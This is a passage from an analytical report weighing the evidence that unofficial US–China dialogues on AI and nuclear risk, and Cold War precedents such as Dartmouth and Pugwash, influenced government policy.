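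"Safety" causes a similar problem because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean both safety and security. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, participants in its dialogue pointed out in October 2025 that *anquan* does not correspond neatly to what Americans mean by "AI security". Americans use that phrase mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber operations, and loss of control. Two delegations could therefore agree to discuss AI *anquan* and arrive with different agendas.

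By June 2026 the project had produced three reports on terminology, and the teams had moved on from weapons to terms related to loss of control, according to CISS. An entry on loss of control would be useful in an emergency, because an official who receives a warning that the other side has "lost control" of a system needs to know what that means. The phrase could mean that engineers cannot predict the system's behaviour, that they cannot shut it down, or that it has copied itself onto other computers.

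Glossaries can be useful to officials without changing policy. The teams took their terms from official documents, so later government texts may contain the same wording because the governments were already using it. Similar wording is therefore even weaker evidence that the glossary influenced government texts than that the IDAIS statements did.

### Scenarios and risk tiers

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams also agreed to set up a working group on scenarios. Its members were to simulate typical military uses of AI and work out what rules should govern AI weapons, what might go wrong, and how to control a crisis. They planned to publish principles for designing such exercises. Scenarios can reveal problems that are hard to see in a definition. For example, two experts may agree on what "human-machine interaction" means but disagree about whether an officer with ten seconds to approve an attack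 is really in control.

Risk tiers would help governments decide which problems to address first. A chatbot's factual errors and an AI-designed pathogen are both AI risks, but only the pathogen might justify an urgent call to another government. The teams have been working on a shared ranking since February 2025. If they finish it, it could help officials decide when to use an incident channel.

Members of the Chinese team have published their own ideas for this work. In a 2026 essay collection from CISS, Sun Chenghao proposed that the two countries develop risk tiers that other countries could also accept. He distinguished technical problems, such as loss of control and systems whose reasoning people cannot understand, from harmful uses, such as terrorism and deepfakes. He considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Instead, he wanted experts to divide nuclear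 operations into steps and identify the risks of using AI in each.

Sun also suggested extending the Biden–Xi principle of human control over nuclear weapons to other strategic weapons, and thought Track II participants could start by discussing which weapons to include. In the same collection, Xiao Qian warned that a government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, and proposed better communication about major AI incidents. These proposals come from individual Chinese participants, and the American team has not endorsed them.

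### The National Committee's recommendations

The National Committee's consensus agreement of October 2025 combines AI safety with commercial interests. The participants wanted both governments to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. This request limits state behaviour more directly than any other in these texts. It is easy to understand, although a secret attack would be hard to trace.

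The participants asked for official talks on AI safety that would focus on making tests compatible, so that each country could understand the other's results without adopting the same rules. They thought this more realistic in the near term than uniform standards. They also wanted the two countries to promote red lines at the United Nations and to invite Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks.

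The participants also recommended a high-level dialogue on loss of control that would include leading AI companies and safety experts. They wanted to protect it from "bilateral pressures" but did not explain how.

The participants described Track II as "often" the only working venue for detailed discussion of some digital issues. They asked the governments to link these dialogues formally to official talks in 2026, and proposed a separate series on AI that would cover commercial uses, compatibility between models, and companies' safety practices.

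Business interests also influenced the agreement. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor industry association, and the participants asked for AI safety talks and for fewer restrictions on chips and rare earths. That doesn't make their safety proposals less sincere, but the agreement is evidence of what a group with commercial interests could accept. Security officials in either capital might object to much of it.

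### Similar wording in official documents

According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, Track II statements, including those from Ditchley and Beijing, "have informed" later official negotiations. The passage does not identify a negotiation or an official who used the statements, so it is more an assertion of influence than evidence of it.

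Some Chinese official language resembles the scientists' requests, but officials did not need IDAIS to suggest it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a call to ensure that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI.) This is close to the shutdown proposal in the Oxford statement, but keeping machines under human control is a common idea. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which came out four months after the Beijing meeting, opens by calling for safety, reliability, controllability and fairness, all words that governments and companies everywhere use about AI.

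China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has more in common with the Venice statement. According to Concordia AI, the plan includes emergency response, mutual recognition of safety tests, and a global framework for sharing threat information. The organisers of the World AI Conference released it within days of the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, too soon for that meeting to have had much influence. The Venice statement was ten months old and could have contributed. But governments had already discussed AI testing at two international summits before Venice, and the Venice signatories praised that work, so the testing proposals in both documents may have come from those summits. Concordia also noted that the central government did not issue the plan directly.

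The closest match is a technical framework for managing severe AI risks, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published in July 2025. It has red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication, and AI research without human control. These overlap heavily with the Beijing red lines. Researchers then tested 18 leading models against the framework. People from both organisations had signed IDAIS statements.

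The laboratory may also have influenced the Venice statement. Its director, Zhou Bowen, publicly proposed yellow warning lines below the red lines in July 2024, two months before the statement recommended early-warning thresholds. Two researchers from his laboratory signed the statement and may have brought the idea from Shanghai, although Western companies were already using similar thresholds. The framework is a guide for developers, not a government rule.

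Getting the same precision into a state-backed text has been harder. Two staff members of the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology signed the Shanghai statement. The academy also promotes voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies, which have 22 signatories. In the version released that week, companies promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields", but the academy did not define those risks or include the five Beijing red lines.

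The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a slower kind of influence. It regards the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks, and as an example of international ideas about AI safety spreading into a different political system. This is plausible, and some of those experts attended IDAIS. But this influence would have come from many contacts over several years, so it is difficult to credit a particular statement.

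Evidence of influence on American policy is weaker. The participants in the National Committee's dialogue described the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as calling for US technological dominance. In Venice, the scientists had asked governments to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. An administration could seek dominance and still cooperate on safety, but the United States held no official AI talks with China for more than a year after the plan came out.

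The incident channel of September 2026 is the official measure closest to the dialogues' advice on US–China relations. The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting between national authorities, and Xiao had proposed better communication about major incidents only months before the announcement. The idea is also obvious to governments used to military hotlines. There has been less progress on the scientists' main request, that governments agree on limits for AI. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories of a later campaign for the kind of limits both men had endorsed in Beijing.

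## Participants' accounts of their influence on governments

Participants sometimes claim that the dialogues changed government policy. Two of these claims are specific enough to check. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on the National Security Council, says Track II meetings helped restore the military talks that China had cut off in August 2022. Jack Shanahan, the retired general from the Thailand meeting, says unofficial talks made possible Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both spoke to NPR in September 2026, and neither named a dialogue, a date or a document.

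Beran's claim is more believable than Shanahan's because she worked for one of the governments that negotiated the result, but she mostly describes officials testing their own ideas. Shanahan's claim goes well beyond what the public record supports.

### Restoring the military talks

For sixteen months after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the two militaries had little direct contact except through routine channels such as defence attachés, according to China-US Focus. Washington badly wanted to resume the talks because encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft were becoming more dangerous. American officials counted more than 180 risky intercepts of US aircraft between 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*.

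Beran said in the KPBS report that her side "floated" ideas in Track II dialogues before taking them into formal negotiations. The ideas concerned the level at which the talks might resume and the topics they would cover. This is a sensible use of an unofficial meeting, because a formal proposal that Beijing rejects is awkward for both governments, while a scholar can ask the same question without committing anyone.

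Suitable meetings existed. USIP's *How to Break the Impasse in U.S.-China Crisis Communication*, written during the freeze, describes years of Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues and crisis simulations that included military participants. (Congress founded USIP, the United States Institute of Peace.) The Brookings–Tsinghua round in Milan, about seven weeks before Woodside, also brought together people with the right backgrounds. But no public evidence connects the Milan round with the negotiations, and Beran did not say whether officials attended the meetings or asked others to raise the ideas.

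In her account, the ideas came from the US government. Washington already wanted to restore the talks, so the dialogues did not persuade it to do so. At most, they helped it learn which version of the talks Beijing might accept.

The outcome shows little sign of a new idea either, since the governments mostly rebuilt what they had before. The two countries' top officers, General CQ Brown and General Liu Zhenli, spoke in December 2023. The defence policy talks followed at the Pentagon on 8–9 January, according to Kuramitsu's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (2024). By November 2024, the maritime meetings and the contacts between theatre commanders had also resumed, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). All three channels that China had cancelled were therefore restored. Track II could still have helped the governments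 decide where to start. Notes showing that a 2023 meeting proposed a call between the top officers as the first step would strongly support Beran, but nobody has published any.

Other officials explained the breakthrough without mentioning Track II. John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, called it "all a result of the discussion" between Biden and Xi, according to NTD's *US, Chinese military officials hold 1st in-person talks since 2020*. But the Associated Press had reported signs of renewed military dialogue three weeks before the summit, in Fortune's *China and U.S. appear to restart military talks despite disputes over Taiwan* (2023), so officials must have done some of the work beforehand. Sullivan and Wang Yi had been meeting since the spring, and their channel could have carried the same ideas.

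Beijing may also have been waiting for a better moment. *U.S.-China Military Dialogue Resumes for First Time in over a Year* (Razdan, 2023) quotes Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He thought China knew that Washington wanted the talks more and might use them as a "bargaining chip". If so, better ideas about levels and topics would not have brought China back much sooner. Those ideas could still have made an agreement easier to finish once China wanted one, and Beran did not claim more than that.

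She has a stake in the question. When she spoke to NPR, she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track II dialogues. But she had also been on the official side of the negotiations, so unlike most Track II participants, she knew what her own government had done with the ideas.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Sullivan (2024) told reporters that day, in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, that it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement. The statement is one sentence in a meeting summary, not a treaty, and it provides no way to check whether either country is complying.

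Shanahan told NPR that this was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the subject in Track II meetings. But the idea was already American policy. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. The United States had made a similar commitment with Britain and France. In February 2023 it included the idea in a draft declaration on military AI for other countries to sign, but had removed the passage by November because some of them were not ready to accept it.

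American officials also raised the idea with China long before Lima. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reported that Jake Sullivan suggested the five permanent members of the Security Council might agree to keep a human in the loop. He was giving a speech on nuclear risks on 2 June 2023, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association* (2023). That autumn, Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, said the White House wanted to talk to China about limiting AI in nuclear command, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). The presidents did not agree on this at Woodside, and Sullivan was to continue the discussion with Wang Yi.

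China resisted for most of 2024. On 2 May, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the American commitment (OODA Loop, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI*, 2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council told a conference that Chinese officials rejected the idea at the Geneva AI talks that month (The Washington Times, 2024). In September, China attended a summit on military AI in Seoul but did not sign its declaration, which included human control over nuclear weapons (Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024). Xi accepted the Lima sentence ten weeks later.

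Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, attributes the result to official bargaining and recalls that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. China was sceptical of American proposals for reducing risks. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so a bilateral agreement with Washington would have exposed a difference between Beijing and Moscow. In the same essay, Sullivan calls Track II discussions valuable but does not credit them with the statement.

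### What unofficial talks could have added

The first dated record of agreement among unofficial participants is a Brookings essay by Hass and Kahl, which China Focus dates to 5 April 2024. They wrote that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached a common understanding that humans must control "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". The teams had probably discussed the subject long before then. Schneider recalled at the Brookings webinar that her first scenarios for the dialogue included AI and nuclear use, and that she had wondered whether the group was ready for it.

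The Chinese experts had accepted the principle at least five weeks before their government reportedly rejected it in Geneva. The dates fit two explanations. The experts may have reached this position before their government did and helped persuade it by November, or the government may have been content for scholars to endorse a principle that it wanted to save for a summit.

The wording is slightly more informative:

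| Date | Source of the wording | What humans should control | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Not a party |
| April 2024 | Brookings–Tsinghua teams | The final decision to use nuclear weapons | Chinese experts agreed |
| September 2024 | Seoul declaration | All actions concerning nuclear weapons | Did not sign |
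| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed |

The American policy could cover even an AI system that analyses satellite images for signs of an incoming attack, because that analysis informs the president's decision. The Lima sentence, like the dialogue's version, covers only the decision itself. China therefore accepted language closer to what its experts had already agreed than to the official American wording, which is the best documentary clue in favour of Shanahan's account.

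It is still weak evidence. Negotiators often narrow a proposal when the other side objects, and they would not have needed a think tank to suggest doing so. In June, Chhabra had also described American policy as keeping autonomous systems away from "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", so officials were already using the narrower idea.

Unofficial talks might have made the idea easier for Beijing to accept. *Too Much Too Soon* discusses "reactive devaluation", the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it. Chinese leaders who distrusted the idea when Sullivan raised it might have taken it more seriously from their own experts. The talks would then have contributed even though Washington had the idea first, but their contribution would be nearly impossible to observe from the American side.

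When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, why China had changed its position since Seoul, he said he couldn't speak for Beijing's decision-making. If he could not or would not explain the change after a year of negotiation, a retired general outside the negotiations is unlikely to know that only Track II made it possible.

### The Thailand meeting

Shanahan's dialogue was more closely connected to the Pentagon than his remark to NPR suggests. The group met in Thailand at about the same time as the official AI talks in Geneva. The American team discussed its plans beforehand with Pentagon officials responsible for policy and emerging technology, and was due to discuss the results with them afterwards, according to DefenseScoop.

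A former senior US official, who spoke anonymously, described one of the group's exercises. An error in a weapon's algorithm causes it to hit another imaginary country's plane and kill the pilot, and the country that owns the weapon insists it was an accident. The official said that in a tense relationship nobody would believe that country unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and been open about how it prepared the weapon. The official thought the exercise had convinced the Chinese participants that general principles weren't enough.

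Participants can judge this sort of influence well because they saw their counterparts change their approach, but they are less able to judge what happened next. A participant in the Thailand meeting also told DefenseScoop that without Track II, AI "probably" would not have been among the topics agreed at Woodside, because officials first needed to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. The suggestion is reasonable, but both governments had their own reasons to discuss AI in 2023, and Glaser had said before the summit that China was interested in talks on rules for AI.

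The channel back to government was partly informal. The participant said that former officials could "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and hoped that the Chinese did something similar. The anonymous official assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information for Chinese intelligence, but didn't mind because a report might reach the Chinese government faster that way.

The group's work on testing may have led to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices*, a December 2024 white paper that summarises 22 recommendations by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts. The experts recommend that militaries test AI systems in realistic conditions throughout their use and identify possible catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command systems. They also recommend that governments consider standards for investigating serious incidents.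 The former official had described a plan for investigations as part of the Thailand group's guidelines, so the paper is probably the group's, although neither source makes the connection.

If it is, the group would have started its work on testing around the beginning of 2023, when the military talks were still frozen, because the paper resulted from nearly two years of discussion.

The Washington Times reported in June 2024 that the US government also wanted to use the AI talks to exchange information with China on how to test and evaluate military systems, and to rank the risks of military AI. The Pentagon may have taken the testing idea from Shanahan's group, or the group may have chosen a subject that it knew the Pentagon cared about. The briefings show that the participants had access, but not which side influenced the other. Neither government is known to have adopted the 22 recommendations.

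### What the Brookings and Tsinghua teams claimed

Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue gave their public account of the Lima statement at the webinar on 10 January 2025, eight weeks after the summit. Kahl said that human control of nuclear launch decisions was one of the areas of agreement that had emerged in the dialogue, and that the team was proud that the presidents had "endorsed this principle." He implied that the dialogue had influenced the statement but did not say so. Kahl had also been the Pentagon's top policy official in the administration that wrote the 2022 review, so he may have brought American policy to the dialogue as much as he took ideas back from it.

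Forrest, whose foundation helps to pay for the dialogue, went further and seemed to credit the joint glossary with the nuclear agreement. The timing makes this unlikely. The teams first published the glossary on 30 August 2024, according to the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and by Sullivan's account the governments had already been negotiating for most of a year. China declined to sign the Seoul declaration eleven days after the glossary came out. Officials could have seen earlier drafts, but Forrest spoke of the glossary's publication.

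The Chinese speakers did not claim credit for the statement. Lu Chuanying recalled that almost everyone in the crisis exercises had stressed keeping humans in the loop. Xiao Qian thought the project had achieved its original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, but said that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and, to some degree, "very limited". This modest assessment is somewhat more credible because Xiao helped start the dialogue and had reason to present it as a success.

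Schneider added that the United States had published policies on military AI, while participants in the dialogue were still waiting for similar public statements from China. In 2024, therefore, only a Chinese commitment was missing, and the most useful account would come from a Chinese official who could explain why the government made one.

### Why testimony is weak evidence of cause

Participants know what they discussed and whom they briefed, but they rarely see the memos, intelligence reports or arguments between ministries that lead to a decision. When a government later adopts something they recommended, they may naturally see a connection even if officials had already had the same idea for years.

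Selective memory makes the problem worse, because people explaining to reporters what Track II achieves seldom mention work that led to no agreement. Shanahan's group, for example, worked on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons from about 2020, but no US–China agreement on one followed. An account that includes only the successes will make almost any dialogue look influential. According to one USIP analysis, dialogues can go on for many years "without tangible outcomes or achievements."

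Officials, by contrast, are biased toward understating the influence of private dialogues. Kirby had good reason to credit the president he worked for, and Sullivan was describing his own negotiation. Governments also value deniability, which they would lose by crediting a private dialogue. Their silence about Track II is therefore poor evidence that it had no influence.

Shanahan's claim that an agreement was possible "only" because of unofficial talks is especially hard to justify, because it requires knowing that the agreement would have failed without them. After years of unofficial crisis dialogues and simulations, USIP still described the official arrangements as mostly communication links and non-binding guidelines. The dialogues were not enough to produce stronger arrangements in that case, although they may have been necessary in others.

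The most convincing evidence of influence would be a dated document from inside a government. CISS and Brookings have sent summary reports to government departments, and those reports presumably still exist. The case would be strong if a report from early 2024 recommended a narrower nuclear commitment and an official draft used the same wording soon afterwards. It would be stronger if no earlier government document contained that wording.

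Independent confirmation from both sides would also help. If a former Chinese official described hearing the American ideas about military talks in a particular Track II meeting, Beran's claim would no longer depend on one person. Testimony from someone with nothing to gain, such as an official who opposed the dialogues, would be better than another interview with an organiser.

Researchers could also compare successful proposals with failed ones. In November 2023, American officials proposed a crisis hotline, advance notice of missile launches and measures to avoid clashes in space. China declined another meeting and had not given a substantive reply by May 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. If unofficial groups had worked on human control but not on these proposals, that would favour Shanahan's view. If they had worked just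 as hard on all of them, China's own interests would be a better explanation. The groups keep most of their agendas private, so researchers cannot yet make this comparison.

### Access to government in Washington and Beijing

Li argues in China Focus that good ideas from Track II dialogues are rarely taken to officials in Washington, because the researchers who attend the dialogues and the specialists who advise Congress on AI work in "largely separate professional worlds". Private foundations fund the dialogues, whereas much of the influential policy research comes from think tanks that depend on government contracts and donors close to the defence industry. These think tanks concentrate on keeping America's technological lead. Li gives no source for this division and concedes that some people belong to both groups.

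The glossary is Li's main example. Li considers it more precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terms, but there is no process for bringing its definitions into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops US technical standards. Li recommends appointing people to connect the dialogues with standards bodies in both countries, recruiting participants into government, and having them brief Congress.

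Li's description seems more accurate for Congress and for the period since January 2025 than for the years in which both claimed successes took place. Kahl and Beran held senior posts in the Biden administration, Shanahan had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and his team was briefing Pentagon officials in 2024, so they did not need a new mechanism to reach the executive branch. But their access depended on who was in office. After January 2025, Kahl's and Beran's former colleagues were no longer running policy, and participants told NPR that the Trump administration was less engaged.

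Hass and Edelman, both former officials, discussed scepticism about Track II on the Brookings podcast. Hass said he had encountered it both inside government and after leaving. Edelman answered that officials don't have time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and rely on outside experts to do that work. He didn't think Track II could ever claim better access than official talks, but he hoped it could offer better ideas.

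Chinese scientists have a more direct way to influence policy at home than American participants, who may have to persuade a former colleague to read a report. A Chinese participant may already be writing advice for the government. Li describes the researchers at IDAIS as people who advise their governments on AI policy, and says Chinese AI governance institutions are closer to the state than Western ones. China's AI safety association, for example, includes two agencies with direct government ties.

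However, a scientist who advises Beijing on AI rules, such as safety tests for chatbots, may have no contact with the military and party leaders who decide how China controls its nuclear weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua team was better placed to influence nuclear policy, since it included people from military institutions and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Even so, after the team agreed on human control, the Chinese government rejected the idea in Geneva.

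Close ties also make it harder to tell who is influencing whom. When a Chinese expert accepts a principle in a private meeting, the expert may be about to recommend it to the government, or may be repeating a position that officials have already approved. In the second case, Washington would still learn something useful about what Beijing might accept, much as Beran described for the military talks, but the dialogue would not have caused the change in Chinese policy.

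## Research on unofficial diplomacy and earlier cases

Governments have not released the papers that would show whether unofficial AI dialogues influenced them. For some Cold War dialogues, such papers are now public, including letters between the leaders and records of the negotiations. They show that an idea from an unofficial meeting can reach a head of government within weeks and become the subject of official talks, yet still be left out of the treaty that follows.

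### How scholars judge Track II

Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, and William Davidson, a psychiatrist, introduced the term "track two diplomacy" in 1981. They argued that leaders facing an adversary have to look strong and suspicious, which makes it hard for their officials to explore concessions. Private citizens can explore them more safely. Montville and Davidson saw track two diplomacy as a supplement to official diplomacy.

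President Eisenhower had apparently reached much the same view two decades earlier. Norman Cousins, who edited the magazine *Saturday Review*, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that Eisenhower asked him in 1959 to find out whether private Americans and Soviets could hold regular talks. Eisenhower thought diplomats took fixed positions early because they feared that any conciliatory remark would look weak. If private citizens found an opening, they could report it, and the diplomats could start from there.

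Later scholars asked how to tell whether unofficial diplomacy worked. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, ran workshops for Israelis and Palestinians. He looked at whether participants came to see the conflict differently and whether their new ideas then reached political debate and decisions at home. Kelman recognised that these two aims can conflict. People far from power are freer to change their minds but have less influence, and those who return home too sympathetic to the other side may lose their influence altogether.

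The political scientist Esra Çuhadar concentrated on the second result. In 2009 she compared unofficial initiatives on water and Jerusalem in the Israeli–Palestinian negotiations to see what had passed into the official process. Peter Jones, a former Canadian official who has organised many dialogues, stressed in a 2015 book that such dialogues have different purposes. Some groups try to draft a solution that officials could use soon, while others try to change how experts think about a problem over many years. A dialogue of the second kind may seem like a failure if researchers look only for its wording in the next agreement.

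By these standards, a list of meetings is the weakest evidence of success, because it shows only that people came. Evidence that participants changed their views is stronger, and evidence that officials used the participants' ideas is stronger still. The hardest thing to show is that the government would have acted differently without the dialogue.

Critics often say that Track II participants mainly talk to people who already agree with them. Organisers have good reason to choose such people, since they make a productive discussion more likely. Guest and colleagues, for example, advise inviting participants who are keen to work with others on AI safety and will follow the rules of the meeting. But, as with the IDAIS statements, an agreement between such participants is less informative than one in which someone gives up a position they have defended for years.

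### Dartmouth during the Cuban missile crisis

Eisenhower's request led to the Dartmouth Conferences, which first met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1960 and then alternated between the United States and the Soviet Union. The organisers did not admit the public or journalists. According to an article in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, participants knew that their recommendations would reach officials through unofficial routes.

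In October 1962 the Soviet delegates had just arrived for a meeting in Andover, Massachusetts, when President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba. Cousins recalled that the Americans offered to put them on the next plane home. The Soviets said they would stay if the Americans wanted to continue, and the two delegations talked all week.

Cousins described the meeting as "something of a minor clearing house" for messages. Pope John XXIII asked the group to find out whether the two governments would welcome a public appeal from him. He wanted to propose that the Soviets withdraw their ships and the Americans lift the blockade. Khrushchev agreed, according to Cousins. But Kennedy replied that the problem was the missiles already in Cuba, and that the United States would have to destroy them if they were still there at six o'clock on Saturday.

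Cousins told this story about 25 years later, and some of the days he remembered don't match the record. He recalled watching Kennedy's broadcast on a Sunday night, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis* (2002) dates it to Monday, 22 October. He also recalled hearing that Khrushchev had backed down just before the Saturday deadline, though Khrushchev's letter is dated Sunday, 28 October. These errors don't prove that Cousins was wrong about the messages, but his account of Kennedy's ultimatum needs support from a document from the time.

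Even if Cousins's account is entirely accurate, the group did not settle the crisis. It carried an offer that Kennedy considered beside the point. The two leaders reached their agreement by writing to each other. They already had a private channel before the crisis began, and Kennedy had welcomed the chance to keep using it in his 8 October *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. The conference provided another route for messages, which included the Vatican.

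Its more lasting contribution was giving Cousins access to Khrushchev. The Pope later asked Cousins to seek the release of Josyf Slipyj, a Ukrainian archbishop whom the Soviets had held since the end of the Second World War. Cousins said the Vatican chose him because of his Dartmouth contacts and his role as a go-between during the crisis. He met Khrushchev in the Kremlin, and the Soviets freed Slipyj.

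Pietrobon (2016) found that Cousins also served twice as Kennedy's emissary to Khrushchev, in 1962 and 1963, when talks on banning nuclear tests had stalled. Pietrobon considers this an important and overlooked part of the test ban treaty's history. Dartmouth helped make Cousins a trusted messenger, but his work for Kennedy was official business and no longer really Track II.

The organisers made a larger claim, reported in another Dartmouth Alumni Magazine article, that the conferences helped to keep communication open through the shooting-down of an American U-2 spy plane, the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Vietnam War. The Soviets shot down the U-2 in May 1960, months before the first conference, so the talks could only have helped with the aftermath. Checking the dates similarly weakens organisers' claims about continuity in the AI dialogues.

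### The "black boxes" of Pugwash

At the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, Cold War scientists came up with an idea for checking compliance with a nuclear test ban. The history of that idea is unusually well documented.

By 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without entering the other's territory. Underground tests were harder to identify because distant seismometers could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy.

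At the tenth Pugwash Conference, in London on 3–7 September 1962, scientists suggested putting automatic seismic stations inside the nuclear states. The following March, the Federation of American Scientists explained in its newsletter that these "black boxes" would contain sealed recording equipment, under the control of an international body or the other side. Better recordings would leave fewer unexplained tremors, so inspectors might need to visit less often.

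The idea reached the top of the Soviet government within three weeks. On 28 September, Khrushchev accepted the stations in principle and offered to put two or three on Soviet territory (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). He wrote that the Soviet scientists and prominent American scientists at Pugwash had approved the suggestion, and concluded that the governments could now "move ahead quickly".

Kennedy discussed the letter with his advisers the next day. In the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, one adviser wonders whether Khrushchev has ever offered such stations before, and Kennedy asks about Pugwash. Kennedy replied on 8 October, calling the suggestions interesting. But he added that his own scientists thought the system would need many more than two or three stations, and that some inspections would still be necessary.

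Britain was also cautious. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan said in November that the system would need a very large number of boxes and that someone might tamper with them (The Press, *A-TEST BAN*, 1962). In December a British minister told Parliament that the stations could not identify every tremor (Hansard, 1962).

After the missile crisis, Khrushchev proposed three sites for the stations and accepted two or three inspections a year. On 28 December, Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, objected that all three sites were outside the most active earthquake zones, where the stations would be most useful. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent. He also dismissed the argument that the scientists had already agreed, writing that the Americans who signed the Pugwash statement had spoken only for themselves and that "none were seismologists".

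The leaders disagreed about whose idea it was. Khrushchev credited two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney, while Kennedy had heard it was a Soviet proposal. The press attributed it to three American and three Soviet scientists. The confusion probably helped Khrushchev, who could accept a British suggestion more easily than an American demand. Kennedy had more reason to be wary of an idea he thought was Soviet.

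American and Soviet officials then held ten meetings between 14 and 31 January 1963, with British officials joining partway through. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the Soviets handed over a list of 73 existing seismic stations. The Americans proposed sites for automatic stations, and both sides supplied measurements of background noise at possible locations. The delegates were now discussing the scientists' idea in enough detail to choose sites for the instruments. But they still disagreed about inspections, and the Soviets ended the meetings, moving the subject to the Geneva disarmament conference.

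By March, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, down from the twelve to twenty it had once requested. Neither side would go further.

The treaty that the three governments signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The black boxes had no part in it because they were designed to detect underground tests. Khrushchev had written before the January talks that the two sides did not seem to differ on the three environments the treaty covered.

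This case of transfer is as clear as one could expect, because the archives record the meeting, the leader who adopted the idea, and what the negotiators did with it. But transfer was not enough, because seismologists could estimate how many tremors would remain unexplained but could not decide how much risk of cheating the US Senate would accept or how many foreign inspectors Khrushchev would allow. The proposal may have helped by keeping the subject under discussion after the missile crisis. Khrushchev's offer of inspections was not entirely new, however, since the Soviets had already proposed three a year between 1959 and 1961.

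### Historians' disagreement about Pugwash

Many accounts give Pugwash more credit than this. Gardels, who presents IDAIS as Pugwash's successor, says Pugwash influenced the 1963 test ban and treaties on missile defence and the spread of nuclear weapons. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that networks of scientists and doctors contributed significantly to arms control, particularly on the Soviet side. His publisher acknowledges that many observers consider these networks' influence negligible and credit the Reagan administration alone with ending the Cold War. A reviewer in *Physics Today* found Evangelista's argument powerful and noted its extraordinary detail on how Khrushchev's approach to the test ban developed.

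The evidence that Pugwash changed people's minds is stronger for missile defence. American scientists argued that defences against nuclear missiles could make war more likely. If one country could stop most incoming missiles, the other might fear it could no longer retaliate after an attack, and would build more missiles or be tempted to strike first. Limiting defences would keep both countries vulnerable and therefore cautious.

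Soviet participants did not at first accept the American view of missile defence, and the Americans worked hard to persuade them, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) in *Article Review Forum No. 852*. Missile defence was on the agenda at Dubrovnik in September 1963, and the proceedings that Pugwash (1963) sent to heads of state include an American paper on its effects. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences nine years later. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (HSFK) credits Pugwash and a smaller Soviet–American study group with a major contribution to changing Moscow's position.

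This case partly answers the criticism about like-minded participants, because the two sides began with a real disagreement. However, the process took most of a decade, and Soviet leaders had other reasons to limit an expensive arms race. Influence could also be indirect. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, attended the conference in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, as an observer. By 1972 he was President Nixon's national security adviser and helped negotiate the missile-defence treaty, but nobody could say how much the conference had influenced him.

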